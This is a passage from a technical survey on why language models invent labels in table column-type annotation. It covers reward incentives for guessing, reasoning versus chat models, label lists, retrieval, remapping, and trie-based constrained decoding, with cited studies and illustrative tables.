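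The computer-command questions include about 105 whose correct answer is that the record doesn't settle the matter. GPT-5.5 got 80.8% of these right without thinking, 76.9% at medium effort and 84.3% at high effort. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning interferes with abstention. But the drop at medium effort is only four questions, and Sonnet did slightly better with thinking than without.

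*HalluWorld* gives the model the facts it needs in the prompt, so it measures reading and inference rather than recall. For annotation, this is closer to choosing from a list of labels than to recalling them from memory. A model can work out a chess position more accurately by reasoning, but it has no comparable way to work out whether a DBpedia class is named FilmDirector or MovieDirector.

### From answering a question to choosing a label

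In open-recall column typing, as in these tests, the model must retrieve a fact from memory and may fail to detect when it can't. Jung and Gonen found that models' abstention rates on nonexistent things had a correlation of 0.78 with their rates on rare real things, against 0.31 for common ones. Many DBpedia classes are probably rare in training text, so a model that makes up a meaning for "entermolecule chemistry" might also guess when it can't recall a class name.

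When a model guesses wrong in SimpleQA or AA-Omniscience, its answer is often something that exists. If the question asks when someone was born, for example, every plausible year exists, so the model can be wrong without inventing anything. The equivalent error in annotation is answering River for the lake column. Neither test separates this kind of error from an invention.

The questions in *PHANTOMBENCH* contain an invented name, and the model fails if it accepts the name as real. In column typing, the lakes in the column are real and their class exists, so any invented name comes from the model. A model could often accept invented names in questions but rarely produce its own, or the reverse.

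Abstention also matters less in column typing. Much of the gap between o1 and o3, and between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, reflects how often each model declines to answer. A column-typing prompt that only asks for a DBpedia type gives the model little reason to decline, and abstaining can't raise its MMTU score. If both versions of a model answer every time, their invented-label rates depend on how well each remembers the class names and whether its guesses match real ones.

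The good results on existence questions also don't mean that a reasoning model would detect its own invented labels. Jung and Gonen asked whether a thing exists at all. A model can correctly answer that freshwater lakes exist without checking whether DBpedia has a class for them.

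## Why reasoning training could increase or reduce invention

A model invents a label when it fails to recall the real one and then writes a made-up name instead of a wrong valid label or "I do not know". Let *m* be the share of columns whose label the model fails to recall, and *g* the share of those failures that end in a made-up name. The invented-label rate is then:

*h* = *m* × *g*

Reasoning training could change both factors. Extra thinking may help a model recall more names, which lowers *m*. But training rewards and the errors that build up in a long chain of thought may make it more likely to fill a gap with a plausible invention, which raises *g*.

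The main experiments on these effects used mathematics problems, short factual questions and questions about internet standards. None used an annotation task, so any conclusion about column types is an inference from other tasks.

### When a guess costs nothing

Suppose a scoring rule gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. A guess with probability *q* of being right has an expected score of *q*, and "I do not know" scores zero, so guessing is better whenever *q* is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rule is a main reason hallucination survives the later stages of training.

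A model might have to assign a DBpedia class to a column of film directors with only a vague memory of the class names. The probabilities below are made up.

| Answer | Model's probability that it is correct | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, wrong answers lose one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FilmDirector | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| MovieDirector | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| Person | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
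| Director | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| I do not know | – | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the best answer is the invented label FilmDirector. With a penalty of one point, the best answer is to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and deduct *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of a guess is then:

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

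This is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, and 0.9 means a penalty of nine. Few benchmarks work this way. Of ten popular ones that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine give no credit for answering "I don't know". MMTU's accuracy score doesn't either.

The same incentive applies to chat models, because their developers also want high benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues asked the chat model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

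Some of the errors also originate earlier, when a model first learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided its confidence matches its accuracy. Numeric identifiers are close to arbitrary in this sense, and readable class names are less so. Reasoning and chat versions of a model start from the same base model, so the theorem helps explain why both invent labels but not why one would invent more.

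### Reinforcement learning and refusals

The incentive may be stronger for reasoning models, because their reinforcement learning often uses the one-point rule directly as the reward. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested how this reward affects how often a model abstains. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing, even though the prompt instructed the model to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer.

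Refusals fell in all four models. On unanswerable word problems, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before this training and 8% afterwards. The comparison is closely matched because the baseline for each model is the same model before the training.

The remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which the model earned the point only by refusing to answer. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by altering ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a fact needed to solve them. About 87% of the alterations in a manually checked sample were sound.

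| Refusal rate after training | Word problems, standard training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, standard training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

All the questions behind these figures are unanswerable, so higher figures are better. The smallest model hardly changed with a share of 10% and needed 30% or more on average.

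The expected rewards suggest why a small share of unanswerable problems can be enough to teach a model to refuse. If a model gives a problem a probability *u* of being unanswerable, refusing has an expected reward of *u*, and attempting it has an expected reward of (1 − *u*) × *q*, where *q* is the model's chance of success if the problem is sound. At a *u* of 0.1, refusing is better if *q* is below about 11%. Once a model learns to spot a missing fact, *u* rises and refusing is the better choice much more often. However, a model that overestimates *u* will also refuse some problems that it could have solved. Most of the losses in accuracy on answerable mathematics were between zero and five percentage points, but accuracy on one set of 40 competition problems fell by up to ten.

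The factual results are harder to apply to annotation because the test questions, such as where all aliens are located, have no answer, whereas a column of film directors does have a DBpedia type. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether the retrained models also refused factual questions they could have answered, so a rate of 99% may partly reflect a general reluctance to answer.

Column-typing prompts also give a model little reason to abstain, so training may have few refusals to remove. Reinforcement learning could still make the guesses worse, but this experiment doesn't show that.

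*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) offers a reason why reinforcement learning can leave a confident error in place. The model learns only from the answers it produces during training. If it nearly always writes the invented label FilmDirector, usually every attempt scores zero and training provides no signal for correcting the error. For example, if the model writes the correct label, MovieDirector, once in a thousand attempts, a batch of 16 will contain it only about 1.6% of the time. This explains how an invented label could survive training, but not how training would create one, and it applies only if the training tasks include something like column typing.

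Rewards can also reduce invention. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can teach models to retrieve stored facts better. One of its results suggests that they don't do this well by default. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, by 1.1 points on one set of factual questions and 1.3 on another, but didn't help with mathematics. So the problem may be less reinforcement learning itself than its use mainly on mathematics and code.

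### Training stages

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, argue that the effect depends on how developers build the reasoning model. They compared twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA, without search tools. They sorted the models by training pipeline:

- Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning: the model first imitates written chains of thought, then practises on problems with checkable answers.
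- Reinforcement learning only: the model skips the imitation stage.
- Fine-tuning only: the model imitates chains of thought, usually from a stronger model, and gets no reinforcement learning. This is also known as distillation.

| Pipeline | Reasoning model | Change on SimpleQA, points | Change on TriviaQA, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | +4.7 | +2.2 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B | +0.9 | +4.0 |
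| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-9B | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | −3.1 | −29.9 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | +0.6 | −20.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +0.1 | −5.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −2.3 | −1.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.3 | −16.0 |
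| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | −5.0 | +1.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B | −2.6 | +1.7 |

The four models with both stages improved on both tests, and the other eight had lower average scores than their counterparts. The margin of error is about one point, so some of the SimpleQA gains could be chance, but the TriviaQA gains are too large for that.

The pattern is clear, but the training pipeline may not be its cause. Yao and colleagues used released models and didn't train any themselves, so the groups also differ in training data, developer and effort. Three of the four models with both stages were compared with a chat model, while the other eight were compared with base models. If the tuning that turns a base model into a chat model reduces factual accuracy somewhat, those three had an easier comparison. The Qwen3-32B result comes from turning thinking on and off in one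 model, so it doesn't test the training pipeline.

Yao and colleagues examined wrong answers from one model of each type and looked for two behaviours. In flaw repetition, a model keeps rephrasing the same faulty idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. DeepMath-Zero, for example, repeated one made-up line of television dialogue and never gave an answer. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer contradicts the chain of thought. When one distilled model was asked who founded a jazz group, its chain of thought concluded that it was Freddie Keppard, but its final answer was Fred Hager.

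| Share of wrong answers | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages (GLM-4-Z1-32B) | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only (DeepMath-Zero) | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning only (a distilled Qwen model) | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Both behaviours are more common in DeepMath-Zero than in the model with both stages, but they account for less than a quarter of DeepMath-Zero's wrong answers on either test. Their effect on invented labels is uncertain. Flaw repetition could lower the invented-label rate by making more replies unparseable. A mismatch could replace a correct Lake with either a made-up name or a real but incorrect label such as River.

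Yao and colleagues also measured how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and defined confidence as the share of replies that matched the most common answer. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. It fell from 0.146 to 0.120 in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was trained with both stages. It rose from about 0.114 to 0.156 in DeepMath-Zero, from about 0.110 to 0.183 in Qwen3-14B, and slightly in a distilled 14-billion-parameter model. Such overconfidence could matter for annotation, because if a model always gives the same made-up class name, repeating the question won't reveal that the name is made up.

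A further test is less convincing. Yao and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. They report that the probes worked worse on models that had only one training stage, and conclude that these models had lost information about their own uncertainty. But nine of the ten published probe scores are identical to the models' TriviaQA accuracies. This could be a copying error, or the probes may have predicted "correct" every time, which would produce the same scores. Either way, the scores are weak evidence that the models had lost this information.

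The idea that heavy retraining overwrites stored facts is simple but does not fit the evidence well. Of the models Yao and colleagues measured, GLM-4-Z1-32B had by far the largest weight changes, yet its accuracy rose. DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points on TriviaQA even though its weights changed least. It may still have stored the facts but failed to retrieve them.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* cites Li and Ng as evidence against the two-stage pipeline. They found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after fine-tuning. Surveys have also oversimplified Yao and colleagues' result. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among studies that consistently find more hallucination in reasoning models, although a third of the models Yao and colleagues tested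 improved.

If the pipeline account holds for annotation, DeepSeek-R1 should recall DBpedia types at least as well as DeepSeek-V3, while small distilled models might do worse than their base models. Qwen3-8B belongs to the group that Yao and colleagues describe as distilled, but the MMTU leaderboard only compares its results with thinking on and off, so it can't show whether the model does worse than its base model.

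### False steps that survive

A long chain of thought gives a model more chances to state something false and then build on it. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, traced this process in reasoning on questions about the documents that define internet protocols, which gave them a closed body of knowledge to check each claim against. They compared chains that led to correct answers with those that led to wrong ones, and separated questions with true premises from questions that contained about three false statements each.

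| Average per chain of thought | Correct answers | Wrong answers, true premises | Wrong answers, false premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| False claims | 0.3 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Times the model revisited a claim | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hesitations, such as "but wait" | 12.7 | 27.9 | 15.8 |
| Repetitions of each key claim | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that reflection often strengthens a false claim. The model revisits the claim and becomes more confident in it without finding real support. They attribute this partly to a tendency to agree with the prompt. In some cases a model identified a statement in the question as false, but then made up further claims to support it.

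The same data contain a good deal of evidence that errors don't simply snowball. When the premises were true, the models corrected or rejected 54% of their own false claims and repeated key claims hardly more often than in correct answers. This true-premise group is the one that most resembles column typing. Because Lu and colleagues sorted the chains by outcome, hard questions could have caused both the hesitation and the wrong answers.

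They also rewrote a step in the middle of a reasoning chain. The models accepted about 72% of these edits, but only 22.5% of the wrong answers became correct. Earlier edits changed more of what followed than later ones did. The low success rate fits the idea that false beliefs persist, but it also suggests that the written chain only partly determines the answer.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues handle the problem of hard questions better. They collected 100 chains of thought per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a version of the model with web search to check the facts in each. On one set of questions, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

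They then compared chains for the same question, which held difficulty constant. If false facts made no difference, plotting the two success rates against each other would give a line with a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so false facts were still associated with wrong answers, though the gap looks much smaller than in the raw percentages.

For the lake column, a chain of thought might run as follows. This is an illustration, not a recorded trace.

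1. The values are Superior, Victoria, Como, Tahoe and Ladoga, which are all lakes.
2. The task wants the most specific type, so Lake may be too general.
3. All five hold fresh water.
4. DBpedia has detailed classes for bodies of water, so it probably has one for freshwater lakes.
5. But wait, is Ladoga fresh water? Yes, it is.
6. The answer is FreshwaterLake.

Only step 4 is false. The check in step 5 is sound, but it tests a claim about Ladoga, not the claim about DBpedia. More checks like this can make the description of the lakes more accurate without correcting the mistake about the vocabulary. A chat model that answers "Lake" immediately never reaches step 4. A model that reasons more carefully could equally stop at step 4, fail to recall any such class, and return to "Lake".

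### How thinking helps recall

Thinking helps when a model can work out the answer from the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and counted one. A model can't work out a class name this way, but Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking also improved recall of simple facts. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, each with thinking on and off.

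One cause is extra computation. A model does a fixed amount of processing for each token, so more tokens before the answer mean more processing. To test this separately from the content of the thinking, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one test and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the length mattered, not just the switch to thinking mode. On the harder test, the benefit increased until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

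The other cause is priming, in which related facts help the model recall the one it needs. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but when allowed to think, it listed the kings in order and got the right one. Gekhman and colleagues then switched thinking off and gave the model the facts from its reasoning, with any statement of the answer removed. The model got it right again, whereas filler of the same length didn't help. Across both tests, short lists of such facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking.

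That benefit was often largest when the model had many attempts. Gekhman and colleagues focus on pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* answers is correct, for *k* up to 100. This measure is lenient for annotation, where a pipeline usually keeps one answer per column. It also doesn't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. With 100 attempts, a model could produce the correct label MovieDirector once and the invented label FilmDirector 99 times and still pass.

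Priming may also work less well for class names. Listing BodyOfWater, Stream and River could easily lead a model to Lake. But listing Film and FilmFestival might make it more likely to invent FilmDirector, because DBpedia names that class MovieDirector.

### When each effect wins

Thinking can retrieve a name only if the model has stored it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as stored if a model, without thinking, could supply the missing name when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

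The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third without thinking. In models built for reasoning, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5–20% of those that weren't stored. Thinking helped most with rare facts. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20 points for the least-read Wikipedia pages and by 11 for the most-read.

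These ranges allow a rough calculation for 1,000 columns. Suppose a chat model directly recalls 70% of the labels it has stored. Its reasoning counterpart recovers half of the remaining stored labels and correctly works out 10% of those not stored. Suppose also, as a guess, that 60% of the reasoning model's failures end in a made-up name, against 40% of the chat model's.

| | Chat, 900 labels stored | Reasoning, 900 labels stored | Chat, 400 labels stored | Reasoning, 400 labels stored |
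|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 630 | 775 | 280 | 400 |
| Failures | 370 | 225 | 720 | 600 |
| Share of failures that are inventions | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Invented labels | 148 | 135 | 288 | 360 |

When most labels are stored, the reasoning model invents slightly fewer labels than the chat model. When few are stored, it invents a quarter more, although it also labels many more columns correctly. In general, reasoning lowers the invented-label rate if it reduces *m* by a larger factor than it increases *g*.

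The same model could therefore invent fewer labels than its chat counterpart on one vocabulary and more on another. Any large model has probably learned common DBpedia classes such as Lake and Film, so reasoning should help there if it has any effect. A model that guesses more readily would do the most harm on rare classes and the numeric codes of specialised ontologies. Wikipedia is an easier test than either, since developers probably prioritise it in training data.

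Calderon and colleagues' test of whether a model has stored a fact needs no access to the model's weights, so an evaluator could adapt it to DBpedia. The evaluator would give the model part of the published class list, cut off just before MovieDirector, and ask it to continue. A model that completes the list correctly but labels the column FilmDirector has stored the right name and failed to retrieve it. If the model can't complete the list either, more reasoning is unlikely to help.

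## Supplying labels, retrieving candidates and constraining the answer

A model that never stored the name MovieDirector can still produce it if the surrounding software supplies the name. The simplest way is to list every permitted label in the prompt. Other systems look up a few likely labels, repair the model's answer afterwards, or block invalid text as the model writes. Lists and lookups make invented labels rarer. Repairs and blocking can bring the invented-label rate *h* to zero, but the resulting label may still be wrong.

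### Listing the labels

When the prompt lists the allowed labels, the model doesn't have to recall them, but it can still answer with a label that isn't on the list. In 2023, about one in ten of ChatGPT's answers fell outside Korini and Bizer's list of 32 labels when the prompt had no worked examples.

Newer models still produce labels outside the permitted list. In *LakeHopper*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on two collections of tables, with 78 and 275 permitted types, and treated annotation as a choice among all the permitted types. TableLlama is an open model trained on table tasks.

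| Model | Off-list answers, 78 types | Off-list answers, 275 types | F1, 78 types | F1, 275 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.4% | 7.8% | 0.451 | 0.318 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 4.1% | 0.584 | 0.499 |
| GPT-5.1 | 14.3% | 2.7% | 0.686 | 0.572 |
| TableLlama | 17.7% | 47.6% | 0.146 | 0.113 |

Three of the four models gave off-list labels less often with the longer list than with the shorter one, possibly because both lists draw on DBpedia and the shorter one, with 78 labels, omits most of DBpedia's classes. An answer that names a real DBpedia class missing from the list counts as off-list, just as an invented class does. On the 275-type tables, GPT-5.1 rarely gave off-list labels but had an F1 of only 0.572, so nearly all of its errors there were incorrect choices from the list.

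Long lists also make queries more expensive and less accurate. In Sun and colleagues' system, a query about the 275-type tables cost about three times as much as one about the 78-type tables, because the prompt included more labels. *ArcheType* reports that accuracy falls as the list grows even when the prompt is well within the model's limit, perhaps because short labels with similar meanings are hard to tell apart.

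Korini and Bizer used a two-step pipeline to avoid long label lists. ChatGPT first decided whether a table was about music, restaurants, hotels or events. A second prompt then listed only the 4 to 15 labels for that topic. F1 rose from 85.3% with the full list to 89.5%, although a gain of four points on only 250 columns could be chance.

The pipeline needs two calls per table, and the second can't correct a mistake in the first. ChatGPT misclassified the topic of about one test table on average. It classified a hotel table as an event table, apparently because the hotel's name included the word "Park". The second prompt then offered only event labels, which did not include HotelName.

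### A short list for each column

Koutras and Freire (2026), in *StraTyper*, build a separate short list for each column from columns that already have types. The candidates come from three places:

- columns with similar names
- columns with similar values
- an index that records which types each individual value has received before

For the lake column, the index might return Lake because "Tahoe" appeared in an earlier column of lakes, and City because "Como" appeared in a column of cities. An inexpensive open model then checks the candidates one at a time against the column. It can accept several or reject them all.

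StraTyper cut the cost of language-model calls by up to half compared with methods that prompt a commercial model about every table. Its recall of the types in columns that mix several kinds of value was also about 36% higher than theirs.

StraTyper creates its own vocabulary, so none of this measures how often a model invents labels when given a fixed one. When no existing type fits a group of columns, it tells a commercial model to propose a new one, so FreshwaterLake would be an acceptable output. Koutras and Freire point out that a user could start the index with an existing vocabulary, but the model would still propose new types for anything the vocabulary didn't cover. Someone who needed only DBpedia classes would have to turn that step off.

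Short lists can't include the correct label if no similar column has received it, and they can spread early mistakes. StraTyper assigns types to whole groups of similar columns, so it can mislabel every column in a badly formed group.

### Looking things up in a knowledge base

Retrieval adds facts about the values in the column. *RACOON* (Wei, Xiao and Balazinska, 2024) links each cell to an entity in Wikidata and counts the types that Wikidata gives for those entities. It then puts a summary in the prompt, for example that six cells are instances of "human". The model still chooses from a list of 255 types taken from Freebase, an older knowledge base.

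Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on about 13,000 columns from Wikipedia tables. In the scores below, an answer is correct if it matches any of the column's correct types.

| How the system linked cells to Wikidata | Linking score | F1 with entity names added | F1 with entity types added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | – | 0.463 | 0.463 |
| Wikidata's search function | 0.40 | 0.493 | 0.522 |
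| ReFinED, a trained entity linker | 0.63 | 0.490 | 0.571 |
| Correct links from the dataset | 1.00 | 0.564 | 0.681 |

Retrieval helped in every condition, but with real linkers it achieved only a quarter to a half of the gain possible with perfect links. Linking errors put the wrong types in the prompt. For example, if the linker takes Como for the city and Victoria for the queen, the prompt will describe a column of mixed types. When the system can't link any cell, it uses the ordinary prompt.

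The facts and the labels should come from the same knowledge base. Wikidata has an "ancient lake" type but DBpedia's ontology has no such class, so a model that is given a summary of Wikidata types and has to answer with a DBpedia class could invent the label AncientLake.

A model with tools can search for candidates itself. ADFr, the system that won the cell-annotation track of SemTab 2025, uses GRASP, a framework that lets a language model search a knowledge graph and write queries against it. For "Como" in the lake table, such a system could search for the name, find both the lake and the city, and check which has the outflow Adda. If neither fitted, it could search again before choosing an identifier.

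Hassanzadeh and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.758 for ADFr, 0.603 for RAGDify, 0.549 for ditlab and 0.226 for Kepler-aSI. RAGDify retrieves candidates by exact and approximate search, then has language models debate which is best. Ditlab annotates each table twice, once with rows and columns swapped. All four entrants drew on the knowledge graph in some way, including the low-scoring Kepler-aSI, so retrieval alone doesn't ensure a good choice. ADFr's lead may also be partly due to a better language model.

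ADFr's precision and recall were equal, so it submitted as many annotations as the answer key contains. About one in four was wrong. If it submitted only identifiers that its searches had returned, none of these errors was an invented identifier, but the published results don't sort errors by kind.

### Mapping a free answer to a valid label

*ArcheType*'s methods for remapping an off-list answer to a permitted label differ in how much computation they need. Looking for a permitted label inside the answer takes almost none but often finds nothing. Finding the permitted label closest in meaning requires a second, smaller model, and querying the original model again requires extra calls. Combining the text search with repeated queries gave the best results in *ArcheType*'s tests, and every method beat leaving the answers unchanged.

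The effect on the error rates depends on how often the replacement is correct. Let *r* be the share of invented labels that remapping turns into the correct label. If the model never abstains and every invented label gets a replacement, the accuracy afterwards is:

accuracy = (1 − *h*) × *p* + *h* × *r*

Here *h* is the invented-label rate and *p* is the accuracy among valid labels, both measured before remapping. For example, a set of 1,000 columns might have an *h* of 0.20, a *p* of 0.65 and an *r* of 0.40.

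| | Before remapping | After remapping |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 520 | 600 |
| Wrong valid labels | 280 | 400 |
| Invented labels | 200 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 52% | 60% |
| Accuracy among valid labels | 65% | 60% |

Remapping corrects 80 of the 200 invented labels and turns the other 120 into valid but wrong DBpedia classes. Before remapping, a vocabulary lookup would have flagged all 200 for review. Afterwards, someone would have to examine the columns to find the 120 errors. Remapping lowers accuracy among valid labels whenever *r* is lower than the original *p*, which seems likely if models invent labels mainly for hard columns.

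*ArcheType*'s results suggest that *r* can be low. One of its comparison systems always chose the permitted label closest in meaning to the model's answer, and another counted off-list answers as errors. With GPT-3.5, the first scored 58.5 on tables from the web and 4.9 on text from historical newspapers, while the second scored 57.2 and 7.9. The systems also used different prompts and sample values, so the scores don't show the effect of remapping alone, but there is no sign that remapping corrected many answers.

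Storing the model's original answer beside its replacement can limit the damage from remapping, because a reviewer can then check the columns where the two differ.

### Asking whether a label fits

In *LakeHopper*, a conventional classifier proposes a column's type, and the language model only has to judge whether it fits. The classifier has one output for each permitted type, so it can't invent a label. If the classifier's confidence in its best guess is below 0.9, the language model receives the column's values, the permitted types and the guess, and answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know".

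A "No" or "I don't know" marks the column for a person to label. The classifier then trains on these new labels and others like them. A mistaken "No" wastes some of the person's time, and a mistaken "Yes" leaves a weak guess in place, but neither can put an invented label into the output.

Among the same columns, ChatGPT chose the right type for 42.4% of those with 78 permitted types and 33.9% of those with 275. When it only had to judge a proposed type, it was right for 80.7% and 87.0%, respectively.

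Much of that improvement comes from changing the question. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and less than 2% of the time on a choice among 78. The score also depends on how many proposals were correct. If 80% were correct, a model that always answered "Yes" would score 80% without catching any errors. Sun and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't report how many wrong proposals ChatGPT caught.

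The comparison with the check removed is better evidence. When only 3.8% of the training columns in the 275-type collection were labelled, the system's F1 was 0.475 with the check and 0.423 without it. When all of them were labelled, the scores were 0.819 and 0.796. The checks cost less than $3 for each new collection of tables. A stronger model was hardly better at checking, which suggests that the question matters more than the model.

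Asking the same question would be less safe if a language model had proposed the label. A checker would agree that FreshwaterLake describes a column containing Superior, Victoria, Como, Tahoe and Ladoga, even if the vocabulary had no such label. In *LakeHopper*, the classifier's fixed set of outputs, rather than the check, guarantees that the label is in the vocabulary. A pipeline that checks free-text labels would still have to look each one up.

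### Constrained decoding with a prefix tree

Constrained decoding prevents invalid labels by letting the model write only text that leads to a permitted label.

1. Split every permitted label into tokens and store them in a prefix tree, also called a trie. Labels that begin with the same tokens share a branch.
2. Start at the root of the tree.
3. Have the model calculate a probability for every token that could come next.
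4. Apply a mask: set the probability of each token that doesn't continue a branch to zero, then rescale the others so that they add up to one.
5. Pick a token and move along its branch.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the model picks the end marker, which the tree allows only after a complete label.

Models work with the logarithms of probabilities, so the software sets the blocked values to minus infinity, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) explains.

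Suppose that only three labels are permitted, Film, FilmFestival and MovieDirector, and that the column contains film directors. The probabilities below are made up.

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | Tokens the tree allows | Probabilities after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Film 0.60, Movie 0.30, Person 0.10 | Film, Movie | Film 0.67, Movie 0.33 |
| Film | Director 0.80, end 0.15, Festival 0.05 | end, Festival | end 0.75, Festival 0.25 |
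| FilmFestival | end 1.00 | end | end 1.00 |
| Movie | Director 1.00 | Director | Director 1.00 |
| MovieDirector | end 1.00 | end | end 1.00 |

Without the mask, a model that always picks the most probable token writes "Film", then "Director", and produces the invented label FilmDirector. With the mask, it still starts with "Film" but can't add "Director", so it picks the end marker and returns Film. That is a valid label, but for movies rather than people, so the mask has prevented an invented label without improving accuracy.

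The model selects "Film" before the mask blocks the continuation that accounted for most of its probability. Comparing complete labels avoids this. Under the model's original probabilities, MovieDirector scores 0.30 (0.30 × 1.00), well above Film at 0.09 (0.60 × 0.15) and FilmFestival at 0.03 (0.60 × 0.05).

| Label | Probability with step-by-step masking | Probability when comparing complete labels |
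|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| FilmFestival | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| MovieDirector | 0.33 | 0.71 |

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this bias and the slowness of the trees as the two main problems with existing methods.

Scoring every complete label takes more computation, but much of it is unnecessary. After "Movie" in this example, only one continuation is possible, so its probability can't help choose between labels. In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) score only the positions where the tree branches. This cut the number of steps by 88–96% on their three largest label sets and worked about as well as scoring every token.

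### Large vocabularies

Commercial services limit how many values a constraint can include. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) reports that OpenAI's limit is 1,000, Google's Gemini fails at about 120, and Anthropic's time limit implies a maximum of a few hundred. DBpedia's several hundred classes would fit within OpenAI's limit but not Gemini's. A medical classification would have too many codes for any of the three.

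People who run their own models can use much larger vocabularies. Xu and Bouyarmane build the tree from characters and work out in advance which tokens are valid at each point. This is difficult because one token can cover several characters and a model may have more than 200,000 tokens. Their method prepared a tree of 100,000 labels in 67 milliseconds, and the stored masks took 8 megabytes. Constrained output was faster than free output when many requests ran at once, because the model stopped as soon as it had completed a label. Wikidata has far more items than any vocabulary they tested.

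The largest real vocabulary in their tests was ICD-10-CM, with 74,719 codes. Every constrained answer was a real code, but none was correct. The mask ensures that the model writes a real code, but the model still has to know which one to use. When *h* is zero and the model never abstains, overall accuracy equals *p*, which was zero here.

### How constraints affect accuracy

Researchers have long suspected that constraints make models less accurate. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that a constraint can't lower expected accuracy if it permits the correct answer and everything else stays the same, including the prompt, the output format and any reasoning before the answer. The probability of the correct answer under the constraint is:

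constrained probability = original probability / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ)

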